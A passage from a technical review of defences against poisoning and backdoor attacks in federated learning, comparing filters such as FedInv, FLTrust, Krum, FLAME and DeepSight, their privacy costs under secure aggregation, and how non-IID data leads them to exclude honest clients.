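FLTrust and loss-based rejection failed against BadNet because a malicious client trains on 92% clean data, so its update mostly agrees with FLTrust's reference and its model has a low loss on clean examples. FLTrust did much better against the replacement attack, which relies on enlarged updates. Multi-Krum's results are harder to explain. On MNIST it did worse than no defence, presumably because the malicious updates were closer together than the honest ones, but on Fashion-MNIST the same attack almost always failed against it.

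In further BadNet tests, Zhao and colleagues set p to 0.4 and the share of triggered examples to 24%, then varied one setting at a time. FedInv's attack success rate stayed low with up to 40% malicious clients, with triggered shares from 8% to 40%, and with data ranging from IID to p = 0.8. The other defences generally got worse with more malicious clients or less IID data. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor with 8% triggered examples worked poorly even against FedAvg, so FedInv's low rate there is weak evidence of its effectiveness.

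Zhao and colleagues also claim that FedInv consistently achieved higher accuracy than the alternatives under untargeted attacks. Their own figures don't support this. They tested four attacks: Gaussian noise, label flipping, the Krum attack, and a back-gradient attack, in which the attacker builds a training set that maximises the model's loss on honest data. Each cell gives FedInv's accuracy, followed by that of loss-based rejection:

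| Attack | MNIST, convolutional network | HAR, fully connected network | MNIST, logistic regression | HAR, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 94.11% / 94.12% | 89.63% / 88.49% | 79.24% / 79.41% | 82.14% / 82.99% |
| Back-gradient | 94.21% / 93.78% | 89.74% / 89.61% | 79.17% / 77.85% | 82.14% / 82.18% |
| Label flipping | 93.47% / 94.42% | 89.52% / 88.49% | 79.31% / 79.47% | 82.05% / 82.96% |
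| Krum | 94.00% / 93.07% | 90.67% / 90.90% | 79.21% / 79.38% | 82.77% / 82.96% |

Loss-based rejection was more accurate than FedInv in 10 of the 16 tests, but the two never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points, and both averaged 86.3%. Multi-Krum also beat FedInv once, by 0.04 points. FedInv reached its accuracy without a validation set, which is useful where the server can't collect clean data.

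With the convolutional network, the FedAvg baseline had 0.00% accuracy on MNIST under Gaussian noise. This is odd because even a model ruined by noise should be right about 10% of the time by chance.

### Attacks that the tests leave out

The convolutional network in these tests has about 63,000 parameters, and the other models are of similar size or smaller. Matching a gradient in a network with millions of parameters is a much harder optimisation problem, and the tests don't show whether the dummy data would still separate malicious clients from honest ones at that size.

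The dummy data also contain no information that wasn't already in the update. Two clients with the same equivalent gradient get the same dummy dataset if the server starts from the same inputs and labels. At best, the reconstruction magnifies differences that look small in the parameters. The experiments don't test the same scoring on the equivalent gradients directly, or a simpler distance on the dummy data, so it is unclear how much of FedInv's success comes from the reconstruction, the Wasserstein distance or the two-stage clustering.

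Clients can get past the filter by misreporting their number of passes or the size of their dataset. Suppose client A from the earlier examples took 100 steps to produce its update (1.0, 0.1), so its equivalent gradient is (0.010, 0.001). Client M sends (10, 1) and reports ten times as many passes over its data, which implies 1,000 steps. M's equivalent gradient is then the same as A's, and the filter can't tell them apart. FedInv doesn't clip the updates it accepts, so M's goes into the average at full length. If M claims ten times as much data instead, the number of steps again rises tenfold, and FedAvg also gives M ten times the weight. The server could set the number of passes and the batch size and clip long updates, but it would still have to trust the dataset sizes that clients report.

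Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the honest updates and knows the aggregation rule, but they did not optimise any of their attacks against FedInv's score. Such an attacker could run the inversion itself and adjust its update until the dummy data's score no longer stood out. Keeping the server's random inputs and labels secret would make this harder, though the attacker could test its update on many random draws of its own.

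The team came closest to such a test with an attack that used decoys, like those FLAME is designed to resist. Some malicious clients sent Gaussian noise and the rest sent backdoored updates. The reported shares of backdoored updates, from 12.5% to 87.5%, correspond to one to seven of the eight malicious clients. FedInv kept the attack success rate low. The cap of N − F probably helped, because it makes the server remove more clients after it has removed the decoys.

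All these results come from FedInv's designers, and independent replications are hard to find.

### Does the reconstruction expose private data?

In FedInv, the server runs a version of an attack that could reveal clients' data, but Zhao and colleagues call their version "privacy-respecting". As evidence, they show one client's original images next to the dummy images that the server produced from that client's update after 700 optimisation steps. The dummy images contain nothing recognisable.

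That outcome is unsurprising because the server used random labels and treated a whole training run as a single gradient. But a curious server could still run a better attack on the update the client sent. Clients in FedInv also send information that such an attack needs. *GUIDE* (2025), which improves reconstructions with models trained to remove noise from images, assumes the server knows the batch size and the number of local steps.

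Gradient inversion attacks have improved since FedInv appeared. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews attacks that use generative models to fill in realistic detail, recover large batches, or accumulate leaked information over several rounds. *FedFG* (2026) reports that images reconstructed from undefended FedAvg look similar to the originals. Training for several steps before sending an update offers less protection than it used to. *NL-SME* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs images from such updates without simulating the client's training.

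Ghosh and Bhattacharya provide the most relevant figures, because their networks, like FedInv's, have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They tested attacks on updates from 250 local steps of training on FEMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten characters. An older attack, which treats the update as a single gradient, reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.6 decibels, or a typical error per pixel of about 21% of the brightness range. Their attack, which averages the gradient over several points along an estimated training path, reached 24.4 decibels, or an error of about 6%.

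Their setting was easier for an attacker than FedInv's. The clients took five steps per pass over their data, so they trained on a few batches repeatedly. Clients in FedInv's MNIST tests held about 3,000 images each, and recovering individual images from an update that mixes so many is much harder.

Valadi and colleagues found that large modern networks resist gradient inversion even when the attacker has two advantages, the correct labels and an update from a single image. Of five modern architectures trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only one allowed a partial reconstruction with recognisable structure. Small design choices affected the results. For example, the attack on an 18-layer residual network worked when normalisation came before each convolution and failed when it came after. They conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern image models, but they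 exclude attackers who have a generative model of the client's kind of data.

FedInv has been shown to work only on small networks, which are also the most exposed to reconstruction. Reconstruction is harder on large networks, which lowers the privacy risk but could also make FedInv's dummy data less informative. In three object-detection models in training mode, Valadi and colleagues found that at around nine in ten points between random noise and the true image, some random step improved the gradient match more than a step towards the image did. FedInv might still work on large networks, because it doesn't need the true images, only dummy data that differ between honest and malicious clients.

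Privacy regulators may want more evidence than unrecognisable reconstructed images. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmissions after heart failure. The Swedish data-protection authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project.

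### FLOT: averaging with the Wasserstein distance

*Optimal Transport Based Dynamic Weighted Federated Aggregation to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance to combine models rather than to detect attackers. In its method, FLOT, the server uses its own validation data to measure each client model's loss. It discards the models with the highest losses and weights the rest, giving more weight to those with lower losses. It then computes the Wasserstein barycentre of the remaining models, which is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to them. With equal weights, the barycentre of {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5} is {0, 1, 3.5}, the average of the sorted values.

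The benefit of the barycentre for neural networks is unclear. If each model is treated as a single point in parameter space, the barycentre is the weighted average of the models, and FLOT amounts to loss-based rejection followed by weighted averaging. If each model is treated as a set of numbers, sorting them to compute the barycentre would mix up parameters with different roles.

FLOT's tests used untargeted data poisoning on two traffic-sign datasets and CIFAR-10, with about a third of the clients malicious. Its basic version reached accuracies of 81.1%, 79.9% and 82.3%, which was 6.8 to 10.5 percentage points better than FedAvg but only 0.6 to 2.2 points better than the best of Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. The comparison doesn't include loss-based rejection with ordinary averaging, which matched FedInv under untargeted attacks, so FLOT's gains may come entirely from the validation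 data.

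## What does each measure detect, and what does it cost?

A filter can't catch a change to an update that leaves its measure unaffected. The table takes the update (1, −1) and compares it with three altered copies:

| Altered copy | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Wasserstein distance between the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −10), ten times as long | 12.7 | 1 | 9 |
| (−1, 1), reversed | 2.8 | −1 | 0 |
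| (1, 1), one sign changed | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

Cosine similarity doesn't detect the inflated copy, and the Wasserstein distance doesn't detect the reversed one, which would push the model in exactly the wrong direction. The Wasserstein distance doesn't account for which parameter holds which value, and the original and reversed updates both contain −1 and 1. The same would probably happen in a large model. If an update has a similar mix of positive and negative values, reversing every sign barely changes their distribution.

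FedInv avoids this problem by applying the Wasserstein distance to data features instead of raw parameters. It compares the dummy images one pixel position at a time, so it ignores only the order of the images and never matches values from different positions.

DeepSight's update energies also fail to detect reversed updates because they add up absolute values. A reversed update has the same NEUPs and the same number of Threshold Exceedings as the original. The clustering might separate the two, but DeepSight rejects a cluster only if enough of its members have few Threshold Exceedings, so it would accept a cluster of reversed updates from clients with varied data. DeepSight is designed to detect backdoors, and this attack is untargeted.

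Adding the same vector to two updates doesn't change the Euclidean distance between them, so Krum gives the same result for updates as for full local models. Cosine similarity can change. If the global model is (20, 20), the local models of clients A and M from the earlier examples are (21, 20.1) and (17, 19.5). The cosine similarity of these models is 0.996, although the two updates point in almost opposite directions.

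Each measure can catch some harmful updates that the other misses. Suppose the server's reference is (1, 0) and it accepts updates within a distance of 1.1. It rejects (10, 0) but accepts (−0.05, 0), which points backwards. A limit on the cosine would accept (10, 0) and reject (−0.05, 0). Nie, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore use both measures in BPFL, the system presented in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. BPFL accepts a local model only if it passes both tests against a reference model that the server trains on 200 clean examples.

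In tests with 50 clients, attacks lowered BPFL's accuracy by less than 6% on three datasets with IID data and by less than 10% on a non-IID dataset. FLTrust came second. Nie and colleagues credit BPFL's two measures, but these may not explain the difference, because FLTrust also controls length by rescaling. The Wasserstein distance limit also needs tuning for each task. Nie and colleagues used a cosine limit of 0.99 throughout, but a distance limit of 0.93 on three datasets and 30 on CIFAR-10.

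### The five filters side by side

| Filter | What it compares | With what | Honest majority needed? | Clean data needed? | Treatment of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Updates, by Euclidean distance | Other clients' updates | Yes | No | Keeps one and excludes the rest |
| FLAME | Updates, by cosine distance | Other clients' updates | Yes | No | Excludes those outside the majority cluster |
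| FLTrust | Updates, by cosine similarity | The server's own update | No | Yes | Weights them by similarity, with zero weight at 90 degrees or more |
| DeepSight | Output-layer changes, and predictions on random inputs | Other clients' measurements | Yes | No | Excludes suspicious clusters |
| FedInv | Dummy datasets, by Wasserstein distance | Other clients' dummy datasets | Yes | No | Excludes at least F clients |

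In *MUDGUARD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object to requiring either an honest majority or clean data. They argue that FLTrust's root dataset has to resemble the clients' private data and that collecting such data defeats the purpose of federated learning.

In one system, the server calculates an adjusted cosine similarity between every pair of updates and uses it to cluster the clients. It then averages each cluster separately and sends the average only to that cluster's members. The server never has to decide which cluster is honest, so attackers can outnumber honest clients and still harm only their own model. This works only if the clustering correctly separates attackers from honest clients. Honest clients placed in different clusters also no longer share a model.

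### The server's work

With 100 clients, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Krum and FLAME compare every pair, while FLTrust makes 100 comparisons after a short training run on the root dataset. For a model with a million parameters, Krum's distances take about five billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Pairwise comparison is therefore practical at this scale if the server can read the updates, but with 10,000 clients there are about 50 million pairs.

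DeepSight also compares pairs, but its measurements have only one value per class, so most of its computation probably goes into the DDifs. Running three sets of 20,000 random inputs through 101 models takes about 6.1 million predictions per round.

FedInv needs 100 inversions and 4,950 dataset comparisons per round. On MNIST, the comparisons require about 39 million one-dimensional distances, but the inversions are likely to take longer. If each inversion takes 700 optimisation steps, the number Zhao and colleagues used for their example images, the server performs 70,000 steps per round. Each step calculates how the model's gradient changes with the dummy data, which takes more computation than an ordinary training step. The inversions are independent, so the server can run them in parallel.

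### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that all these filters need. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes the usual method. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C want to send the first coordinates of their updates, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. A and B agree on the mask 5, A and C on −3, and B and C on 8. The first client in each pair adds the mask:

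- A sends 1.0 + 5 − 3 = 3.0.
- B sends 0.9 − 5 + 8 = 3.9.
- C sends 1.1 + 3 − 8 = −3.9.

The messages add up to 3.0, the sum of the true values. In a real system, clients convert their updates to integers and calculate modulo a large prime, so that a masked update looks like random numbers. *FORTA* (2025) notes that a small prime risks errors in the result, while a large one adds overhead.

When clients mask their updates, the server can still run FedAvg, which needs only the sum. But it can't run a similarity filter, because it can't compute the true distances and angles between updates from the masked ones. If an attacker sends a harmful update, the server can detect only its effect on the total.

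### Computing distances from shares

So and colleagues' system, BREA, reveals the distances between updates but keeps the updates themselves hidden. Each client splits its update into shares and sends one to every other client. A small example shows how this works. Suppose two clients have updates consisting of a single number, 2 and 5. The first picks a line that passes through 2 at θ = 0, such as 2 + 3θ, and the second picks 5 − θ. The slopes are random. Three other clients receive the lines' values at θ = 1, 2 and 3:

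| Receiving client | Share of the first update | Share of the second update | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| θ = 2 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| θ = 3 | 11 | 2 | 81 |

Each receiving client sends only the squared difference to the server. The three results lie on the curve 9 − 24θ + 16θ², which equals 9 at θ = 0, the true squared distance between the updates 2 and 5. No receiving client can work out either update from its own share.

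The server does this for every pair and runs Multi-Krum on the distances. The clients then add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server reconstructs the sum. An error-correcting code lets the server recover the right answer even if some clients report false results. The server learns only the pairwise distances and the sum.

These protections require many honest clients. With N clients, of which A are malicious and D drop out, BREA needs

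N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T),

where m is the number of updates that the server selects and T is the number of clients that can pool their shares without learning anybody's update. So and colleagues tested 40 clients with up to 12 malicious. At 12, the formula allows the server to select at most 13 updates, and if nobody drops out, T can be at most 7. The convergence proof also assumes IID data, and communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

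*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also has clients calculate distances from shares. The server uses the distances to find each update's nearest neighbours, averages those neighbours, and then applies a robust aggregation rule. The clients do not learn which updates are neighbours.

Other designs use two servers. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked gradients and encrypted masks, and the other holds the decryption key. Together they calculate each gradient's length and its cosine similarity to a standard gradient, without either seeing the gradient. If the servers colluded, they could remove the masks.

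Compressing the vectors before comparing them reduces the work but makes the result less exact. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shows that if compression changes inner products between vectors of length one by at most ε, a true cosine c becomes, with high probability, at least (c − ε)/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, a cosine of 0.97 could fall to 0.79, so a strict threshold might exclude an honest client.

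### Computing on encrypted updates

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, use homomorphic encryption, which allows servers to calculate with encrypted numbers. At least two servers take part, and all of them have to cooperate to decrypt anything. To run Krum:

1. The servers jointly generate an encrypted random number r that none of them knows.
2. Each client splits its update into one part per server, multiplies the parts by r under encryption and sends them.
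3. The servers calculate the squared differences between every pair of updates, still encrypted, and decrypt the results. Each result is the true value multiplied by r².
4. They add up the differences and choose the update with the lowest Krum score.

Multiplying every distance by r² doesn't change their order, so Krum selects the same client as it would without encryption. Kasyap and colleagues measured the following traffic for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers:

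| Clients | Pairs | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.110 GB | 0.026 GB |
| 50 | 1,225 | 3.220 GB | 0.132 GB |
| 100 | 4,950 | 13.030 GB | 0.263 GB |
| 200 | 19,900 | 26.180 GB | 0.527 GB |

With 100 clients, Krum needs about 50 times as much traffic as FLTrust, which fits the number of comparisons each makes (4,950 for Krum and 100 for FLTrust). Krum's traffic figure for 200 clients looks too low. It is only double the figure for 100 clients, although the number of pairs quadruples and the paper describes the overhead as quadratic.

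Kasyap and colleagues also report that their system runs up to 10 times faster than ELSA and up to 100 times faster than Prio, two earlier private systems. They measured this with a simple limit on the size of updates, because ELSA doesn't support more complex rules. The speed-up therefore doesn't apply to Krum or FLTrust.

The published FLTrust protocol has two apparent flaws. First, it decrypts the product of the client's and the server's updates for each parameter before adding the products up. The server knows its own update, so it can divide it out and obtain the client's update multiplied by r, which reveals the update's direction but not its length. Second, the printed formula for the trust score doesn't divide by the length of the client's update, so a client could get ten times the weight by making its update ten times as long.

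Wang and colleagues measured how much time and traffic private clustering of clients requires. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each round took 48 seconds and used 5,909 MB of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. Before they optimised the cryptography, each round took 95 seconds and used 16,331 MB.

Even when updates are hidden from the server, attackers can recover an honest client's update if that client is the only honest one in their cluster. They do this by subtracting their own contributions from the cluster's average. Wang and colleagues add random noise to make this harder.

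### Proving that an update or a filter is sound

In BPFL, the clients do most of the cryptographic work. Each client sends a masked model with a zero-knowledge proof that the model passes the distance and cosine tests, without revealing the model itself. For a small image network, the one-off setup took 64.56 seconds, generating each proof took 28.2 seconds, and checking it took 0.24 seconds. A server with 100 clients would spend about 24 seconds per round checking proofs.

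The mask is a weak point, however. All clients add the same random vector to their models, and they agree on it only once, during setup. The global model that the server calculates carries the same mask, so from the second round on, the server can subtract that model from a client's masked model to get the client's exact update. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting masked models removes the mask, but argue that nobody can recover training data from the differences alone. The server also has its own reference model, though, which must be close to the clients' models for the tests to work. The server could presumably use this reference model in place of the true global model in a gradient inversion attack.

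Lesaignoux and colleagues instead have the server, which reads every update, produce the proofs. They consider pairwise comparison impractical, so the server scales all updates to the same length, adds them up and excludes any update whose cosine similarity to the sum is below a fixed threshold. At the threshold of 0.903 used in the timing tests, the server would keep A, B and D of the six example clients and exclude E, M and, very narrowly, C.

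Each client publishes a commitment to every parameter, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. The server then proves that its similarities, exclusions and average are consistent with the commitments. The estimated times are:

| Clients | Parameters | Producing the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
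| 1,000 | 1 million | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated these times by counting operations, and ran their prototype separately. The times apply only if the server honestly checks the length of each update. If clients must prove the length themselves, each needs about 156 more seconds for a model with a million parameters, and checking the proofs of 1,000 clients takes another 28 minutes.

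The commitments include a random number, so outsiders can't find a parameter by trying every possible value. The simpler commitments in BREA and PRoVeFL lack this random number, and a rounded parameter can take only a limited number of values, so anyone who sees its commitment could probably recover it this way.

Restricting the filter to operations that are easy to prove reduced accuracy only slightly. Across three datasets and six attacks, the model's accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of FedAvg without an attack. The drop was 1.8 points with the team's earlier filter, which is harder to verify, and 4.1 points with Krum.

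The more detailed filters would be harder to run privately, since the servers would have to compute DeepSight's predictions or FedInv's inversions under encryption. FedInv also conflicts with the purpose of secure aggregation, because its server must reconstruct data from each client's update.

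## Why are honest clients with unusual data excluded?

Client E in the running example is honest, but FLAME excludes it, and so does Multi-Krum when set to keep four updates. FLTrust gives it only 5% of the weight. Distance and cosine similarity measure how much an update differs from other updates, but they don't show whether unusual data or an attack caused the difference.

Suppose M sends (0.2, −1.0) instead of (−3, −0.5). This is E's update with the sign of the second parameter reversed. E's and M's updates now have the same length (1.02), the same distance from the reference (1, 0) (1.28) and the same cosine similarity with it (0.20). A rule that uses only these numbers has to treat E and M alike. Comparing every pair of clients helps only a little. E's Krum score is 3.79 and M's is 4.96, while A to D all score below 0.5. To keep E and exclude M, the server would have to know in advance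 to set its cutoff between 3.79 and 4.96.

Non-IID data makes such cases common, because it can spread honest updates so widely that a malicious one fits among them. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes malicious updates as increasingly hard to distinguish from honest ones under these conditions. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) lists Krum and Multi-Krum among the rules that rely heavily on honest clients having similar data.

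### The Dirichlet parameter

Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among the clients. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) describe the common method in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*. For each class, they draw random client shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution and divide the images of that class accordingly. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes the shares more uneven.

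With K clients, the average share is 1/K and its standard deviation is

(1/K) · √( (K − 1) / (Kα + 1) ).

With 100 clients, each client gets 1% of a class's images on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points at α = 0.9 and 1.8 points at α = 0.3. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the average is 50 images. A client's chance of getting fewer than five images of a given class is about 11% at α = 0.9 and 38% at α = 0.3. Li, Ngai and Voigt used α = 0.1 with 20 clients, which left every client without images of some classes.

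This method varies only the mix of labels and the amount of data, but real hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that standard tests use 20 to 100 such synthetic clients, and instead examines natural splits between hospitals.

### Detection rates as the data become more skewed

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, measured how often filters catch a malicious client and how often they flag honest ones. They simulated 100 clients, of which ten took part in each round, one of them malicious. The attacker began planting a simple backdoor with a visible trigger after 1,000 rounds and continued for 200. The researchers used α = 0.9 for mild skew and α = 0.3 for severe skew. Each cell gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate:

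| Dataset | α | Multi-Krum | FLAME | DeepSight | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 94% / 34% | 99% / 33% | 74% / 60% | 99% / 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 58% / 38% | 62% / 38% | 57% / 45% | 99% / 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 98% / 22% | 97% / 23% | 39% / 33% | 98% / 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 2% / 33% | 5% / 33% | 75% / 65% | 98% / 9% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.9 | 100% / 22% | 100% / 22% | 57% / 46% | 98% / 2% |
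| EMNIST | 0.3 | 9% / 32% | 9% / 32% | 49% / 47% | 98% / 8% |

FLAME's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changes because the filter rejects about the same number of clients at both settings, four out of ten per round judging by the rates. Rejecting four clients at random would catch the attacker 40% of the time, so FLAME's 62% is only moderately better than chance. On CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, FLAME rejected about three clients per round, so random choice would have caught the attacker 30% of the time. At α = 0.3, FLAME caught it 5% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the attacker must have looked more ordinary than most of the honest clients.

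Li, Gu and colleagues examined the updates on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3. The attacker had a dataset of typical size and skew, and its updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones. Honest clients whose updates were long and varied a lot between rounds were flagged most often.

DeepSight did poorly at every setting. On CIFAR-100, its true positive rate rose from 39% to 75% as the data became more skewed, but only because it rejected more clients overall, both honest and malicious. Its true positive rate was never more than 14 percentage points above its false positive rate in these tests. By contrast, DeepSight made no mistakes in Rieger and colleagues' tests on Reddit and device traffic. Those tests had 100 clients per round instead of ten, which presumably gave the clustering algorithm much more data.

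Coward includes this comparison to show that its own defence works better, so there was no particular reason to optimise the older filters. Still, FLAME did very well in the same tests at α = 0.9, which suggests that the skew, not a bad implementation, caused its failure at α = 0.3. With this failure, the attack success rate under FLAME on CIFAR-10 rose from 10% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%.

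### What exclusion costs

When a filter excludes a client, the model learns less from that client's kind of data. For a small step, the drop in a client's loss is roughly proportional to how far the model moves along that client's own update. If the server averages the updates from all five honest clients, the model moves 0.41 along E's update and 0.82 along A's. If it averages only those from A to D, the model moves 0.26 along E's update, over a third less, and 0.95 along A's, so it becomes worse for E's users and slightly better for A's.

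This exclusion may reinforce itself. As long as the model does badly on E's data, E's updates will probably remain unusual, so the filter will keep rejecting them.

*FUSE* (2026) measures how often filters reject honest clients in q-fair federated learning, which gives more weight to clients on whose data the model does badly. A filter that screened updates by length rejected between 22% and 36% of submissions from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, and up to 92% under one attack. It caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious submissions. FUSE's own filter rejected at most 10% of the worst-served group's submissions and caught at least 86% of the malicious ones. These figures don't measure how much accuracy the clients lost.

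Such losses may barely affect overall accuracy. If a group makes up 5% of users and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. It falls further when a rule discards most of the clients. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's tests on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, Krum's accuracy was 72% with IID data and 27% at α = 0.1, while plain averaging reached 80% and 63%. Krum keeps only one update per round, and at α = 0.1 no single client's data represent the whole.

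*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* examines which hospitals are worse off under robust aggregation, and separates the damage a malicious hospital does from the loss of the honest data it would otherwise have contributed. Even a perfect filter can't recover that data. Some robust rules weight clients by dataset size to preserve accuracy, but their protection then depends on the attackers' share of the data instead of the number of attackers, so one very large malicious hospital could be enough to defeat them.

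### Why cosine similarity weakens late in training

Honest updates can stop resembling each other even when the clients' data are alike. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that this happens late in training. At first, the model has a lot to learn from every client's data, so honest updates share a large component. As the model converges, that component shrinks, leaving mostly random variation from the examples each client happened to draw.

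A simple model shows how quickly the signal disappears. Let u be the common part of the honest updates and s the typical length of the random part. In a model with many parameters, the cosine similarity between two honest updates is roughly

‖u‖² / ( ‖u‖² + s² ).

If the shared part u and the random part are equally long, the cosine between two honest updates is 0.5. If u is a tenth as long as the random part, the cosine is about 0.01, so honest updates are almost at right angles to one another. A malicious update at right angles to all the others then looks normal.

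The filters fail because the part that updates have in common shrinks faster than the random part. Che and colleagues emphasise that updates become shorter, but this alone wouldn't matter, because shrinking every update to a hundredth of its length would leave all the cosines and Krum's ranking unchanged.

They also estimate that about half of the honest updates would have a negative cosine with the average update. This is plausible when the reference is separate from the clients' updates, as in FLTrust, which would give those clients no weight. But an average of all the updates includes each client's own. With ten clients and random updates of equal length, every client's cosine with the average is about 1/√10, or 0.32, so a filter that rejects negative values would keep every client, including the attacker.

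The argument assumes that each honest client's updates average out to zero. With non-IID data, they may cancel out only across clients. E would keep pulling the model towards its own data even after convergence, and might stand out more as the part of the updates that clients share disappears.

In Che and colleagues' main test, ten clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10, and two of them labelled dogs as cats. Between rounds 21 and 50, the attack success rate was 47% with FedAvg, 42% with Multi-Krum, 51% with FLTrust, and 33% with a filter that combined cosine similarity with a check of the output layer. The results fit the argument, but the test was small and Che and colleagues were promoting their own defence. The *Coward* tests also limit how far the argument applies. In those tests, the attack began after 1,000 rounds, and FLAME, which compares angles, still caught 99% of malicious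 updates on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9.

Secure-CHG switches methods when the loss stops falling quickly. It then multiplies each client's output-layer gradient by the client's training loss, on the grounds that poisoned examples remain hard to fit. This lowered the attack success rate to 19%. However, clients report their own loss, so a malicious client could report a low one.

### Grouping clients and adjusting thresholds

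One remedy, called bucketing, is to average clients' updates in small random groups before filtering. Suppose the server pairs A with E, B with M and C with D, and M sends its original (−3, −0.5). The averages are (0.60, 0.55), (−1.05, −0.25) and (0.95, 0.10). E's pair is 0.57 away from the pair of C and D, whereas E alone was 1.20 away from A. M's pair is still about 2 away from both other pairs. If the server rejects M's pair, it also loses B's update for that round. But the pairs change every round, so each honest client, including E, is paired with M and lost only a fifth of the time.

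Bucketing also increases the share of inputs that attackers can corrupt. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, pairing produces 50 groups, of which up to 20 contain an attacker. With groups of three, there are about 33 groups, and the attackers could spoil more than half. Bucketing therefore works best when there are few attackers.

The server can instead group clients with similar data, but then it has to know which clients' data is similar. Rassou and Gonzalez's FoggyTrust groups clients this way, with mixed results.

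Other methods set the filter's limits based on the updates. Li, Ngai and Voigt tested one that shortens long updates to the median length seen so far in training, splits the clients into two clusters by cosine distance and averages the larger cluster. Five of the 20 clients trained their models in the wrong direction. With IID data from CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78%, compared with 10% for the same clustering without the length limit. When the clients' data differed strongly (α = 0.1), accuracy with the limit fell to 24%. The limit controlled the length of the updates, but it couldn't correct the clustering when honest updates pointed in different directions.

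*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) estimates how far honest updates spread and limits the influence of updates beyond that range. It presents a proof of robustness for non-IID data, and its method needs only an estimate of the number of malicious clients. Xiao and colleagues avoid excluding clients by turning unusual updates towards a trusted reference, but this requires clean data.

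Coward has the server plant its own backdoor instead of comparing updates. Before each round, the server trains this backdoor into the global model, using images unrelated to the task. If a client plants another backdoor with a different target, it tends to overwrite the server's, so the server rejects clients whose models no longer respond to its trigger. This works much better than the similarity filters in the table, but honest clients with very skewed data can also erase the server's backdoor, which raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 4% to 10%. When attackers tried to imitate the server's backdoor and changed their guess of its target every round, the true positive rate fell to 62.5%, although their own attack succeeded only 23% of the time.

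### How the honest clients' training settings matter

The server can also weaken backdoors by changing how honest clients train. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, studied settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of passes over the data. They tested four recent backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and 10% malicious clients. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest attack success rate by 4 to 52 percentage points, depending on the attack. Increasing the number of passes from 2 to 20 lowered it by 13 to 62 points. Smaller batches usually helped too. When honest clients take larger or more training steps, they have more influence on the global model and overwrite more of the backdoor.

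These settings also affect how strong an attack appears in published tests. In the original experiments with A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's post-attack success fell by about 42%, but accuracy on clean data also fell by up to 9.7%.

They recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that decreases slowly, ten passes, and batches of 32. With FoolsGold as the filter, these settings reduced A3FL's average success rate from 95% to 73% during the attack and from 65% to 20% afterwards, even though the attacker adjusted its settings in response. Clean accuracy was about the same. Averaged across the four attacks, good settings worked about as well without a filter as with one.

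The tests covered Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold, but not FLAME, DeepSight or FLTrust. Lachnit and Karame don't report how often the filters rejected honest clients. With non-IID data, more passes move each client's model further towards its own data, so the settings that weaken backdoors may also make honest updates look more suspicious.

They also claim that the recommended settings add little or no computation, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each client made ten passes per round instead of two, so a client that takes part in every round makes 1,640 passes instead of 494, more than three times the computation.

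## Why do small parameter changes pass the filters?

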